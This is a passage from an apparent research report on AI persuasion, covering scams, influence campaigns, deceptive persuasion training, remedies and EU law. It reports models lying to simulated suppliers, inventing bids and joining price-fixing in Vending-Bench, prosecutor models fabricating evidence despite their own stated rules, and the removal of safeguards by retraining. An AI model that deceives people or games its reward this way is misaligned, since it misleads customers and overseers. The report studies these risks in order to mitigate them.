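The judge's verdicts matched human reviewers' 84% of the time, which is good enough to trust the large differences between models. But the instructions introduced the task as a research study, which may have made some models more willing to do it. The newest models tested date from mid-2025, and developers have replaced them several times since, so the exact rates are out of date.

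The evaluation is also a poor guide to fraud, because its harmful statements are obviously harmful. Someone running a scam can ask a model to promote an investment fund or write an affectionate message in Indonesian. Both are ordinary requests, and the model cannot detect that the fund is fake or that the message will come from an invented girlfriend.

### Romance and investment scams

In a romance scam, criminals pose as a partner and eventually ask for money. Many of these scams now lead into an investment scam, in which the supposed partner recommends a trading platform that the criminals control. The criminals combine a companion's skill at making someone feel understood with a salesperson's skill at getting them to commit.

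OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating agency, run from Cambodia, that targeted young men in Indonesia. The scammers prompted ChatGPT manually for some messages and left others to an automated chatbot. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea* describes an earlier "task scam", also probably based in Cambodia. Such scams typically offer people easy online work and later demand a payment to release their earnings. The operation used ChatGPT to translate messages and invent their senders. It followed what OpenAI calls ping, zing and sting, meaning contact, emotion and theft.

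These cases show that scammers use AI, but not whether it helps them take more money. Gressel and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*. They interviewed 145 insiders, found that scam organisations already used language models widely, and estimated that 87% of the labour was structured conversation that a model could take over. In a week-long blinded trial, 46% of people complied with a request from a model, compared with 18% for human operators. Commercial safety filters detected none of the romance scam conversations. The trial gives reason to worry about people's trust in models, but it doesn't show that people who agree to a request in a study would also send a stranger their savings.

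Labour has been one of the main limits on these scams. Suppose one conversation in 200 ends in a payment. A worker who can manage 20 conversations a month then finds a victim about every ten months. If a model writes most of the messages and the worker can supervise 400 conversations a month, the same success rate produces two victims a month, even if the model is no more persuasive than the worker.

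Criminals would still need phone numbers or dating profiles, a convincing trading site and bank accounts to move the money, and each gives somebody a chance to stop them. AI also helps potential victims. According to the headline of the MIT Sloan article, OpenAI says ChatGPT flags more scams than it fuels. But this compares how often people use ChatGPT for each purpose, and one successful fraud can cost far more than many correct warnings save.

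A developer could look for accounts that send the same declaration of love to hundreds of people. Another warning sign would be criminals selling sales data, or a model trained on conversations that ended in payment. In the cases OpenAI describes, scammers used a general chatbot, and nothing suggests they had a model trained to sell.

### Influence campaigns by states and contractors

Propagandists have a harder task than scammers because they need many people to see a message and some to keep believing it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts in Israel whose "sovereignty index" presented Russia favorably. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere and that ChatGPT had written none of them. The operators used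 ChatGPT mainly to write social media posts and comments promoting the site. These posts and comments typically received few views.

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two campaigns in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. It rated their impact at 5 and 4 on a scale of 1 to 6, while most campaigns it tracks rate 1 or 2, according to *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026).

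The campaign with the higher rating was Russian and targeted Latin America. It apparently controlled a think tank called the Social Research Center, whose supposed leader, Mia Clark, did not exist. Local researchers produced most of the think tank's material and seem not to have known whom they were working for. One fake recording, released during protests in Bolivia, had an employee of the state water company claim that the government was about to cut off La Paz's water, which the government denied. But according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, and AI-generated fakes were a minority of the work.

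AI played a larger part in the Iranian campaign, whose operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles and pitch them to editors. OpenAI found almost 100 of these articles across roughly a dozen outlets, one with nearly 2 million Facebook followers (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). The operators also generated batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which received relatively few likes, views or replies. Johnson notes that the articles often drew little reaction too. As with Newstop Africa, OpenAI thought the activity looked like the work of a contractor.

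In both campaigns AI saved labour, but an established outlet or a real researcher supplied the credibility and the audience. Bernays would have recognised this method, and OpenAI said that both campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age". In 2024 LAist quoted Ben Nimmo, an OpenAI investigator, as saying that AI did not solve the problem of distribution. Graphika, a company that studies online networks, found in *Cheap Tricks* that some campaigns relying on mass-produced content got minimal engagement.

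The impact ratings need careful reading because an official denial shows that a rumour worried officials, but not how many people believed it. The Russian operators also took credit in their reports for events they had not caused. Nobody has measured whether either campaign changed opinions.

OpenAI can report only on the use of its own models, and people it refuses may go elsewhere. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI reported in February 2026 that ChatGPT had refused to help someone associated with Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. The same person had used ChatGPT to edit status reports on covert operations. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that such users may switch between models at different stages of their work. A group that runs a downloaded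 model on its own computers leaves no record with any developer.

The signs of a new campaign are still fairly traditional, such as an institute that publishes copied research or a journalist no editor has met. A shift from posting to private conversation would be more worrying, because a trained persuader would have an advantage there that the known campaigns have not used.

### A goal that nobody gave the model

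In all these cases, a person decides what the model should argue for. In *Emergent Persuasion*, Chang, Ho and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model might start persuading without being told to. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and took most of the statements and simulated users from the Attempt to Persuade Evaluation. This time, they instructed the model only to consider a statement and respond to a user who doubted it.

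They first tried steering, which adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity as it writes, without changing its weights. They steered towards traits such as evil, sycophancy and persuasiveness itself. The model took on the traits they checked, but it didn't reliably try to persuade more often.

Fine-tuning, which does change the weights, had a much larger effect. The researchers trained one version of the model on stereotypically evil answers and another on arguments for mild, uncontroversial claims, from which they had removed every deliberately deceptive argument. The table gives the share of first replies that contained an attempt to persuade the user of the statement, for five of the six types of statement.

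| Type of statement | Original model | Trained on evil answers | Trained on harmless persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless fact | 91% | 6% | 93% |
| Harmless opinion | 59% | 29% | 72% |
| Conspiracy theory | 23% | 70% | 59% |
| Controversial position | 78% | 30% | 77% |
| Plainly harmful act | 0% | 82% | 4% |

The last column matters most for commercial persuaders because a developer might reasonably think that honest arguments on mild subjects are safe training data. After that training, the model argued for conspiracy theories more than twice as often. It told a user who opposed kidnapping that such extreme measures might sometimes be necessary, though it argued for only about 4% of the plainly harmful acts.

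The model may have learned to argue for whatever claim it sees, which is a simpler explanation than a new goal of persuading people. In the training examples, the user stated a claim and the model's reply argued for it, and the test also put a claim in front of the model. This habit would still be a hazard in a product that people use to discuss their beliefs. Chang and colleagues tested only one small model, with simulated users. They did not train it on sales, and counted persuasion attempts without measuring whether the attempts worked.

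More capable models have misled others to meet a commercial goal. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, and its score is the money in its bank account at the end. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182 in July 2026, then a record, and invented competing bids to use against its suppliers. In a competitive version of the test, it proposed or joined price-fixing agreements in all six of its games.

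Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) counts a false statement as a lie, rather than a mistake, only if the true figure was in the text available to the model or the model's reasoning shows that it made the figure up on purpose. All three new models lied to suppliers. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda but told a new supplier that its current one charged $1.00, a discount it had requested but not received. The new supplier matched the false price.

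A model could score high without lying. GPT-6 Astra made $15,515, more than any of the models that lied, and Andon Labs never saw it lie. As in the tool markets, models facing the same incentive behaved differently.

Andon Labs supplied the goal of making money in the vending machine test, so the test doesn't show a model choosing its own goal. BusinessDay reports that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, was told to do whatever it took to maximise its balance. Opus 5 worked out for itself that inventing bids would help. The suppliers were also simulated, and a model may treat them differently if it detects the simulation. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) describes a run in which Claude Fable 5.2 recalled details from the paper about the test and suspected that its trading partners were fake.

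Neither study shows a model persuading real people towards an aim of its own. A model that did so would use all its commercial skill and need no outside help. It would reach as many people as the products that use it, until its developer noticed and withdrew it. A developer could look for early signs by running neutral conversations before and after each round of sales training. If the trained version takes sides more often, or keeps returning to the same position in unrelated conversations, the training has changed more than its sales technique.

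### From many harms to a catastrophe

Fraud and covert propaganda can ruin lives and distort elections, but societies usually recover from both. A catastrophe here means damage that a society cannot reverse. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, argued in *Persuasion Tools* (2020) that AI could cause such damage well before it became generally intelligent or had aims of its own. He suggested that if rival groups used increasingly effective persuasion tools, collective judgement could deteriorate until it was too late to deal with other large dangers, including those from AI.

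Beth Barnes, who later founded the evaluation group METR, argued in *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021) that AI might become dangerously persuasive before it became dangerous in other ways. One reason was that conversations provide plenty of training data and quick feedback. People could then settle into beliefs that later arguments can't change, particularly if their AI assistants and companions keep reinforcing them.

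Barnes was right that companies would have feedback data and a reason to train on it, as Chai, Meta and the makers of sales agents have shown. So far, however, this training has produced only moderate gains.

For such gains to become irreversible, they would first have to accumulate. Suppose an assistant moves its users by 1 point every month, and 40% of each shift survives a month, about what the British researchers found. If the remainder keeps fading at the same rate, the total can never exceed

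1 + 0.4 + 0.4² + 0.4³ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 1.7 points

If the surviving 40% instead lasts indefinitely, the total after twelve months is 1 + 11 × 0.4 = 5.4 points and keeps rising. The published experiments can't distinguish between these cases, because the longest follow-ups cover weeks and the fear is about effects over years. Kalla's eight-week trial is mildly reassuring, since regular use of a slanted chatbot had little effect.

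The shifts would also have to survive competing messages and corrections. This requirement is a good reply to the fear that one side will win every argument, but a weaker reply to Kokotajlo. If two assistants, each used by half the voters, pushed in opposite directions with invented figures, the average opinion in a poll might not move, even though both halves of the electorate would now believe false things. Most experiments measure how far opinions shift, and far fewer measure whether people have become worse at judging evidence.

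AI can also improve people's judgement, for example when they ask a chatbot whether a message is a scam. Whether it improves or worsens judgement overall may depend on what companies reward. A company whose product has to please its users has some reason to make it agree with them, as OpenAI's flattering update showed.

Concentrated political power is a more direct route to irreversible damage. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argued that AI could let a small group seize power without the cooperation of the many people it would once have needed. They listed persuasion among the relevant abilities, alongside military and strategic ones. If one leader controlled every major assistant in a country, its citizens could not use a rival product to check what they were told. A persuasive model with goals of its own might also try to influence the people who oversee it.

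Persuasion alone is unlikely to be enough. In Guatemala, removing Árbenz took CIA-trained soldiers as well as Bernays's publicity. A government strong enough to take over every assistant probably already controls the police and much of the press, so it is unclear how much the assistants would add. Tadepalli's and Simon's doubts about persuasion at scale apply here too.

A small effect could still decide a close election, though that is not a catastrophe if voters can reverse the result at the next one. In the worst case, the winner would use the office to take control of the assistants and weaken the courts and the press, so that no fair election followed. Such a leader would gain power with the help of persuasion and then make it permanent through ordinary coercion.

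Misuse by criminals and states has by far the most real-world evidence, though it rarely shows whether the attempts worked. Rewriting a model's instructions has the best experimental evidence, because the bookshop study directly measured the effect on choices. The owner of a widely used assistant, or a government that can command the owner, could do the most harm, because only they already have the model, users' private histories and the audience together. A model pursuing its own goal through the same product could do as much damage, but support for this still comes mostly from argument rather than evidence.

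## Controls on training and deployment

A developer can change how it trains a persuasive model so that the rewards are less likely to teach deception. It can also limit who has access to the finished model and what they may do with it, which makes the model harder to repurpose.

### Instructions and clean examples

Wei and colleagues tried several ways to stop their courtroom models from learning to deceive. The easiest was to give the prosecutor longer instructions that defined the 31 tactics it could use and the 11 it must never use. They also collected 614 arguments in which a judge model found no forbidden tactic, and trained the prosecutor to imitate them. The prosecutor's own model wrote these examples before any persuasion training in one version, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini wrote them in another.

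Both measures helped at first, as the table below shows. When Wei and colleagues then trained the models for 100 steps on the outcome-only reward, the models quickly went back to the forbidden tactics. Models that had imitated GPT-5.4-mini still used fewer of these tactics than models without clean examples.

In one published example, about an assault in 1849, the model lists "No false claims or misrepresentation" in its reasoning as one of the rules it will follow. Its argument then gives a letter a date and a verification history that appear nowhere in the evidence. The model's reward depended only on shifting the juror's view, whether or not the argument followed the rule.

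### A penalty for each forbidden tactic

The most effective single remedy changed the reward itself. After each game, the judge model marked which of the 11 forbidden tactics the prosecutor had used, and the reward became

reward = final belief − starting belief + 0.1 × format score − 0.3 × number of forbidden tactics used

In the earlier example, where the juror starts at 0.1, the honest case earned 0.5 and the case with an invented confession earned 0.8, leaving out the format bonus. If the judge flags the invention and also flags the prosecutor for dictating the juror's belief, the dishonest case earns 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, less than the honest one. If the judge flags only the invention, the dishonest case earns 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, the same as the honest one, so training favours neither.

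The penalty deters invention least when the true evidence is poor. If an honest case could bring the juror only to 0.3, it would earn 0.2, while the invented confession, flagged once, would still earn 0.5. A company with a bad product to sell is in much the same position. The penalty also depends on detection, so if the judge detects only half of all inventions, the average penalty is 0.15 per invention.

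The penalty also applies only once to each kind of tactic. Six invented facts incur the same 0.3 penalty as one, so a model that has already invented a witness can invent a document with no further penalty. This may partly explain why the penalty reduced coercive tactics, such as dictating the juror's belief, more than it reduced distortions of fact. Another possible reason is that the models often failed to identify their own inventions.

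| Remedy | When measured | Fall in forbidden tactics per game, smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Before reinforcement learning | 6.2% | 13.8% |
| Instructions and the model's own clean examples | Before reinforcement learning | 19.2% | 27.2% |
| Instructions and GPT-5.4-mini's clean examples | Before reinforcement learning | 45.1% | 16.4% |
| Instructions and penalty | After 200 steps | 56.7% | 55.3% |
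| Instructions, GPT-5.4-mini's examples and penalty | After 200 steps | 72.1% | 60.5% |

The penalty made the models less persuasive than they would otherwise have become. With instructions and the penalty, the average shift in the juror's belief grew by 27.3% for the smaller model and 26.0% for the larger one, compared with about 76% and 132% under the outcome-only reward. Adding GPT-5.4-mini's examples raised the gains to 31.0% and 48.5%, making this the best combination tested. The remedies had similar effects with a different juror model and in the house-selling and nutrition tasks.

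Wei and colleagues print part of a game in which the smaller model, trained with all three remedies, plays the prosecutor against two men accused of stealing a sailor's clothes. It raises the juror's score from 0.1 to 0.35 and then to 0.82 without inventing a confession or surveillance video. But in those two turns it never mentions that one defendant's wife said she had carried the bag into the front room herself. Leaving out awkward evidence is not among the 11 forbidden tactics, so the penalty does not discourage it.

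The same judge model set the penalties and measured the results, so the prosecutors may partly have learned to get past that judge. The human check of 30 games reduces this concern, since it included games from models halfway through penalty training.

Wei and colleagues also tested whether a model that could spot fabrications would stop making them. They trained models to accept real evidence and honest rewordings of it, and to reject invented claims and evidence with one altered detail. The models became almost perfect at this, yet used about as many forbidden tactics as before. The penalty reduced the tactics without much improving detection. A developer should therefore test what a model does when a lie would help, because skill at detecting false claims is weak evidence of how it will behave then.

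### What honesty costs a sales agent

Some evidence from commerce comes from tests of the sales agent Javo, though the company that sells Javo reported the results. Tannenbaum trained Javo on 34,000 examples that taught it not to offer discounts outside a shop's policy or make claims missing from the shop's catalogue, and to say that it was an AI and fetch a human when asked. A version trained without these examples scored 7.13 out of 10 for selling to simulated customers, compared with 7.01 for the full version. This difference could be chance, since the margin of error for the full version runs from 6.87 to 7.15. On a separate test of following a shop's policies and completing customers' tasks, removing the examples lowered the score from 73% to 58%.

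If these figures are accurate, honesty reduces a sales agent's performance much less than it reduced the prosecutors'. One plausible reason is that a shop assistant can recommend a different product when the first one doesn't fit, while a prosecutor has to argue the case it is given. However, Tannenbaum does not report how often the version without the examples made false claims, so the comparison is better evidence of how the training affects performance than of how much it improves honesty.

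In the live trial, auditors found unsupported claims in 0.15% of Javo's messages and 0.56% of those from the GPT-5.2 agent. Both agents had a filter that checked prices, discounts and policy statements against the shop's data before the customer saw them. Such a filter works regardless of how the company trained the model, but it can only check facts in a database, so it would catch an invented discount but miss an appeal to exaggerated fear.

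### Why a penalty may not survive retraining

A penalty applies only during training. The finished model keeps the habits that the penalty encouraged, but anyone who has the weights can retrain it with a reward that omits the penalty. In the juror example, that retraining would again favour the invented confession.

Wei and colleagues did not retrain their penalised models in this way. The nearest evidence is their finding that habits learned from clean examples faded within 100 steps of outcome-only training. Habits learned under a penalty might last longer, but there is no obvious reason they would be permanent. A small company could afford the equipment, since the experiments needed six data-centre processors, two of which ran the juror and judge.

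Research on other safeguards reaches similar conclusions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that people can undo the safety training of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. *TamperBench* (2026), which tests how well safeguards withstand such changes, cites evidence that training on a few harmful examples can suppress a model's refusals. Even well-meant retraining can weaken safeguards, so a shop that tunes an honest model on its own sales records could accidentally make it less honest.

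Researchers are trying to build safeguards that would take an attacker nearly as many resources to remove as training a new model. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), attackers have defeated leading methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge by retraining it on as few as ten unrelated examples. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) adds that even when a method does remove the information, an attacker may need only a few training steps to restore the behaviour. Making a model forget how to manipulate people is probably harder still, because a sales model needs most of the same skills for its legitimate work.

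### Guarding weights, reward models and sales data

Even if training can't restrict a persuasion skill to one purpose, a company can limit who has access to the model. Keeping the weights on its own servers and restricting staff access make it harder for criminals, states and contractors to copy or retrain the model. The reward model needs the same protection because somebody could use it with a different language model.

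These limits don't constrain the owner, or a government that can give the owner orders. They also fail if a freely available model is good enough. Javo began as Qwen3-32B, which anyone can download, and Tannenbaum reports that training it took 2,240 hours of processor time, which would cost less than $7,000 at an assumed $3 an hour. An outsider would have much more trouble getting the 4.6 million commercial conversations, so a company that guards its weights but shares its transcripts may be protecting the wrong thing.

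Renting out a model without releasing its weights is safer, but users can still weaken its safeguards. Kowal and colleagues weakened GPT-4o's refusals through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, and *TamperBench* describes harmful training data that passes a provider's checks. Researchers have tested the removal of safeguards fairly thoroughly, but nobody seems to have measured how much a stolen sales model or reward model would help someone commit fraud.

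### Keeping advertising apart from answers

A company that sells advertising can separate the system that picks advertisements from the model that answers questions. This addresses the risk that an owner or advertiser will slant the answers. *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that OpenAI does this in ChatGPT. A separate language model reads the conversation and nominates advertisements. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that the advertising system works out what the user wants over several messages and runs an auction.

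*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) compares what several companies say about their products. OpenAI says ChatGPT's advertisements are clearly labeled, appear below the answer and do not influence it. Microsoft also places Copilot's advertisements below the answer, but introduces them with an "ad voice" that explains their connection to the conversation. Google can place advertisements inside its AI-written search summaries in some markets.

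Some researchers have proposed much less separation between information and advertising. *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles* (Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues, 2026) describes designs in which advertisers bid to change the probability of each next word in an answer. Such an answer would have no boundary between the two.

Separation has gaps even when it works as described. The advertising model still reads what the user wrote, which may include a debt or an illness. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* describes Sponsored Agents, which OpenAI began testing in September 2026. They let a user who clicks an advertisement talk to an agent sponsored by the business. Even if ChatGPT's own answers stay neutral, that user is talking to a commercial persuader. Having to click gives the user some warning, but the "Sponsored" labels in the bookshop did little to protect readers.

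The company that built the separation can remove it, and the money at stake is growing. ChatGPT's advertising was reportedly earning an annual rate of about $100 million within six weeks of its January 2026 pilot, according to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026). EconoTimes reports that the rate was $1 billion by the end of August. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) announces broader measurement of advertising results. Businesses have good reasons to want this, but someone training a model to persuade would need the same records of which messages led to a purchase.

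Most of the public evidence that companies keep advertising separate from their assistants' answers comes from the companies' own descriptions. An outside researcher could test this by asking the same questions from accounts with and without advertising and comparing how often advertised brands appear in the answers.

### Restricting memory and personal data

Limits on memory matter most if a company is sold or changes its aim, because a new owner can't use private conversations that the company has deleted. They also make it harder for a model to learn which users reward manipulation, as models trained by Williams and colleagues learned to do. A companion company could keep a user's memories available during conversations but exclude them from training and from any sale of the business. A company can break a promise about a sale more easily than it can recover deleted memories, but deletion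 also removes something many users value.

How much protection comes from restricting an AI system's memory of its users depends on the use. In the British political experiments, information about the listener never added more than one point of persuasion, so hiding it would hardly weaken a political persuader. El-Sayed and colleagues rank personalisation among the less harmful mechanisms in itself, because fitting a sound argument to someone's interests doesn't damage their judgement. It is more dangerous when combined with deception or fear, as a romance scammer might do. Restricting memory also can't stop a user from mentioning an old worry again in the current conversation. This evidence is indirect, and an experiment that gave the same persuader different amounts of memory over several months would be a better test.

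### Checking what operators change

An operator can change an assistant's purpose by rewriting its instructions, without access to the model's weights or old conversations, so the model's developer has to look for such changes. The developer could ask each operator to declare what its assistant is for, then check whether new instructions and a sample of conversations match that declaration.

The developer can't rely on the model to object. *Just Ask for a Table* describes an earlier test by Wu and colleagues of 23 leading models, most of which recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price when the operator gently nudged them to. The paper then looked for defences that an ordinary user could try. The best one involved asking for a table, which puts the prices side by side and leaves less room to undersell the cheaper flight. It cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average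 across ten open models, and to zero in two OpenAI models. It would not help if the operator left out the cheaper flight.

When misuse is rare, false alarms are also a problem. Suppose 100 of a developer's 100,000 operators have redirected their assistants, and a check catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 2% of the rest. It would flag 90 guilty operators and 1,998 innocent ones, so staff would have to investigate about 23 flagged operators to find each guilty one. The check might still miss a fraudster who declares an investment business and asks for investment advertisements. There seems to be no published trial of checks like these on real operators.

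### Logs for outside auditors

Logs mainly guard against an owner secretly changing what an assistant promotes. Useful records include every version of the instructions, the definition of each training reward and a sample of conversations. If an outside body holds copies from the start, the owner can't alter the records later without being noticed.

An audit can still miss a small or targeted change. In Javo's trial, auditors who did not know which agent they were reading reviewed 2,000 randomly chosen conversations for each AI agent, plus any that a complaint or automatic monitor had flagged. If an owner slanted one conversation in 1,000, a random sample of 2,000 would contain two slanted conversations on average, but none about 14% of the time (0.999^2000 ≈ 0.135). If the owner slanted one in 10,000, the sample would contain none about 82% of the time. Auditors would do better to sample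 heavily from conversations on sensitive subjects and with users who seem vulnerable, but they would then be reading the most private conversations.

Javo's company organised that audit itself, but outside researchers have begun to study advertising in chatbots. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) is a large-scale study of who sees advertisements on the free and low-cost versions. This kind of study can help find unfair targeting, but it doesn't examine whether an owner has slanted the answers.

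### Detecting covert selling in text

A detector that reads only the text could help users spot advertisements that owners and operators hide in ordinary answers, even if the company doesn't cooperate. Heineking and colleagues trained several detectors on a public collection of answers from four AI search tools. Language models had inserted advertisements into some of the answers. The researchers then used newer models and four styles of advertising (open or covert, and rational or emotional) to imitate advertisers trying to escape detection.

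The best detector labels individual words and found at least 98.8% of the advertisements in every test. Simpler detectors that need little computing power and could run on a phone or laptop did much worse. One of them, a random forest, found 91% of advertisements like those it had trained on, but only 43% of covert ones from newer models.

The false alarm rates differ even more. The results imply that the best detector wrongly flagged about 0.2% of clean answers and the random forest about 5%. If 100 of 10,000 answers contained a covert advertisement, the best detector would catch about 99 of them and wrongly flag about 22 clean answers. The random forest would catch 43 and wrongly flag more than 500, so most users would soon switch it off.

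A model had inserted each of these artificial advertisements into a finished answer. Much of the bookshop assistants' influence seems to have come from flat descriptions of the unsponsored books. An answer like this may contain no promotional sentence, so a detector would need data on which products were sponsored before it could compare how the model described them.

Selling can also develop over a whole conversation. In *Is this Chatbot Trying to Sell Something?*, Deol, Contro and Brandão (2025) created 630 simulated conversations in which a chatbot recommended a product on request, recommended one unprompted or recommended nothing. GPT-4, given one example of each kind, classified 86.4% correctly. A model of about 400 megabytes was less accurate, at 78.6%, but could run on the user's own device, so nobody else would have to read the conversation. However, an unprompted recommendation is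 not necessarily manipulative.

Deol and colleagues warn that companies could use such work to train chatbots that escape detection. A well-meaning developer could do the same by accident. El-Sayed and colleagues suggest that classifiers for manipulation, such as those Google's Jigsaw unit has built for fearmongering and scapegoating, could filter a model's output or supply a training reward. If one classifier does both jobs, the model may learn to write manipulation that the classifier misses, and the filter will then fail to catch it. A developer can reduce this risk by keeping at least one detector and some human reviewers out of training.

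## Laws and company policies

A rule about persuasive AI can target a product's purpose, a technique, a harm or a model's capability. The target largely determines whether the rule still applies when someone puts the model to a new use. For example, a law on companion apps no longer applies to a companion model that someone has turned into an insurance seller. A ban on deceiving customers covers both products, but it may not cover using the model to deceive voters in an election.

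### The EU ban on harmful manipulation

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulation by AI since February 2025. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* breaks the ban into four conditions, and a practice is illegal only if it meets all of them:

- Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
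- The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to one they would not otherwise have made.
- The distorted behaviour causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

Deception can violate the EU AI Act's ban on manipulative AI even if nobody intended it, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), which bases this on the European Commission's draft guidelines. This matters for a sales model that learned to lie because its training rewarded lying. The ban covers significant harm, which can be physical, psychological, financial or economic, according to Freshfields, another law firm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to SAIG.

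In the bookshop experiment, nobody can tell which individual readers chose a sponsored book because of the instructions to persuade. But the ban in Article 5 also covers effects on groups, so the large gap between the groups could be good evidence of material distortion. The harm test is harder to meet, because a reader who ends up with a different $7 novel is unlikely to have suffered significant harm. Covert selling of cheap goods can therefore work very well and still fall outside Article 5.

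The ban also allows ordinary commerce. *Recital 29* of the Act states that lawful and legitimate advertising practices are not in themselves harmful manipulation. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* includes AI companions designed to increase user engagement in its list of systems unlikely to cause significant harm, provided they don't manipulate or deceive.

Article 5 of the EU AI Act applies regardless of a product's intended purpose, so it still covers a sales agent that is reused for manipulation. An agent that talks a pensioner out of their savings would easily meet the article's harm test. It is unclear whether misleading a voter would also meet it, because the damage is to the election rather than to the voter's money or health.

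### Disclosure and the code for large models

The AI Act's disclosure duties, in Article 50, have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). They cover how chatbots and AI agents identify themselves and how companies mark AI-generated content and label deepfakes (William Fry, *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published*, 2026). Systems already on the market had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks to their output. Breaches can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Faegre Drinker (2026).

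These duties still apply when a chatbot's purpose changes, because it has to identify itself whether it sells sofas or argues about rents. But they don't require an operator to show people the chatbot's instructions. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, showing the instructions was the only notice that weakened persuasion.

The Act also has rules based on capability, which require developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025 lists harmful manipulation as one of four such risks that every signatory must examine. The code describes it as a strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs that targets large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions. Signing is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must still assess and reduce systemic risks. OpenAI, Anthropic and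 Google signed, while Meta, which trains an ad-writing model and companion characters, declined.

Commercial persuaders will often be too small for these rules. The Act presumes a systemic risk if training a model took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A common estimate multiplies the number of parameters by the number of tokens in the training text, and then by six. Javo's starting point, Qwen3-32B, has about 32 billion parameters, and its developer, Alibaba, reports training it on about 36 trillion tokens:

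6 × 32 billion × 36 trillion ≈ 6.9 × 10^24

That is below the threshold, and Javo's sales training would have added well under 1%. The threshold measures only computing power, so a specialised sales agent below it is exempt from the code's manipulation rules, however well it persuades, unless the Commission designates its model individually.

### Two European proposals

On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which would cover some practices that fall below Article 5's harm threshold. It would replace the EU's main directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Article 10 of the proposal would prohibit any trader from running an online interface in a way likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise materially distort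 their economic behaviour, and no one would have to show significant harm. The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

The proposal lists ten design tricks that would be illegal in all circumstances, including false claims of low stock and pre-ticked extras (Stanciuc, 2026, *Digital Fairness Act*). If a model invented a shortage to close a sale, the false claim would be illegal regardless of what the model's makers intended or whether it caused harm. It is less clear how Article 10 would treat the bookshop assistants' main tactic of describing unsponsored books without enthusiasm, since "interface" suggests buttons and menus more than the tone of a recommendation.

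*Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) points out that the proposal also treats a decision to keep using a service as a commercial decision. A companion app's plea not to leave could therefore count as an unfair practice even if the user never pays anything.

Article 17 covers features that encourage compulsive use, including endless scrolling and certain interactions with AI. Companies would mostly have to provide an off switch. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) reports that the Commission considered turning such features off by default but rejected this, partly to avoid disrupting business models. Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights, fears companies will use the switch as a defence for manipulation. Among people who supported EU action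 on addictive design in the Commission's consultation, 58% wanted users to have to opt in. An off switch is harder to imagine for an AI companion's clinginess than for autoplay, because the clinginess is part of how the model talks.

The EU KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed on 17 September, goes further for minors. Providers of AI companions and general chatbots that minors can access would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". By default, chatbots could not reuse what a child told them in earlier conversations unless safety required it. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, notes that the relevant article doesn't expressly address training, although training can produce the behaviour it restricts. A provider could comply by adding instructions to a model that it still rewards for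 engagement. Providers would also have to assess the risk of dependence before release, although dependence may take months to appear.

Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, observe that the two proposals are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. Neither is law yet, as Parliament and the member states still have to negotiate both. The Digital Fairness Act would apply only 12 months after it enters into force, so probably not before 2028.

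### American consumer law and companion laws

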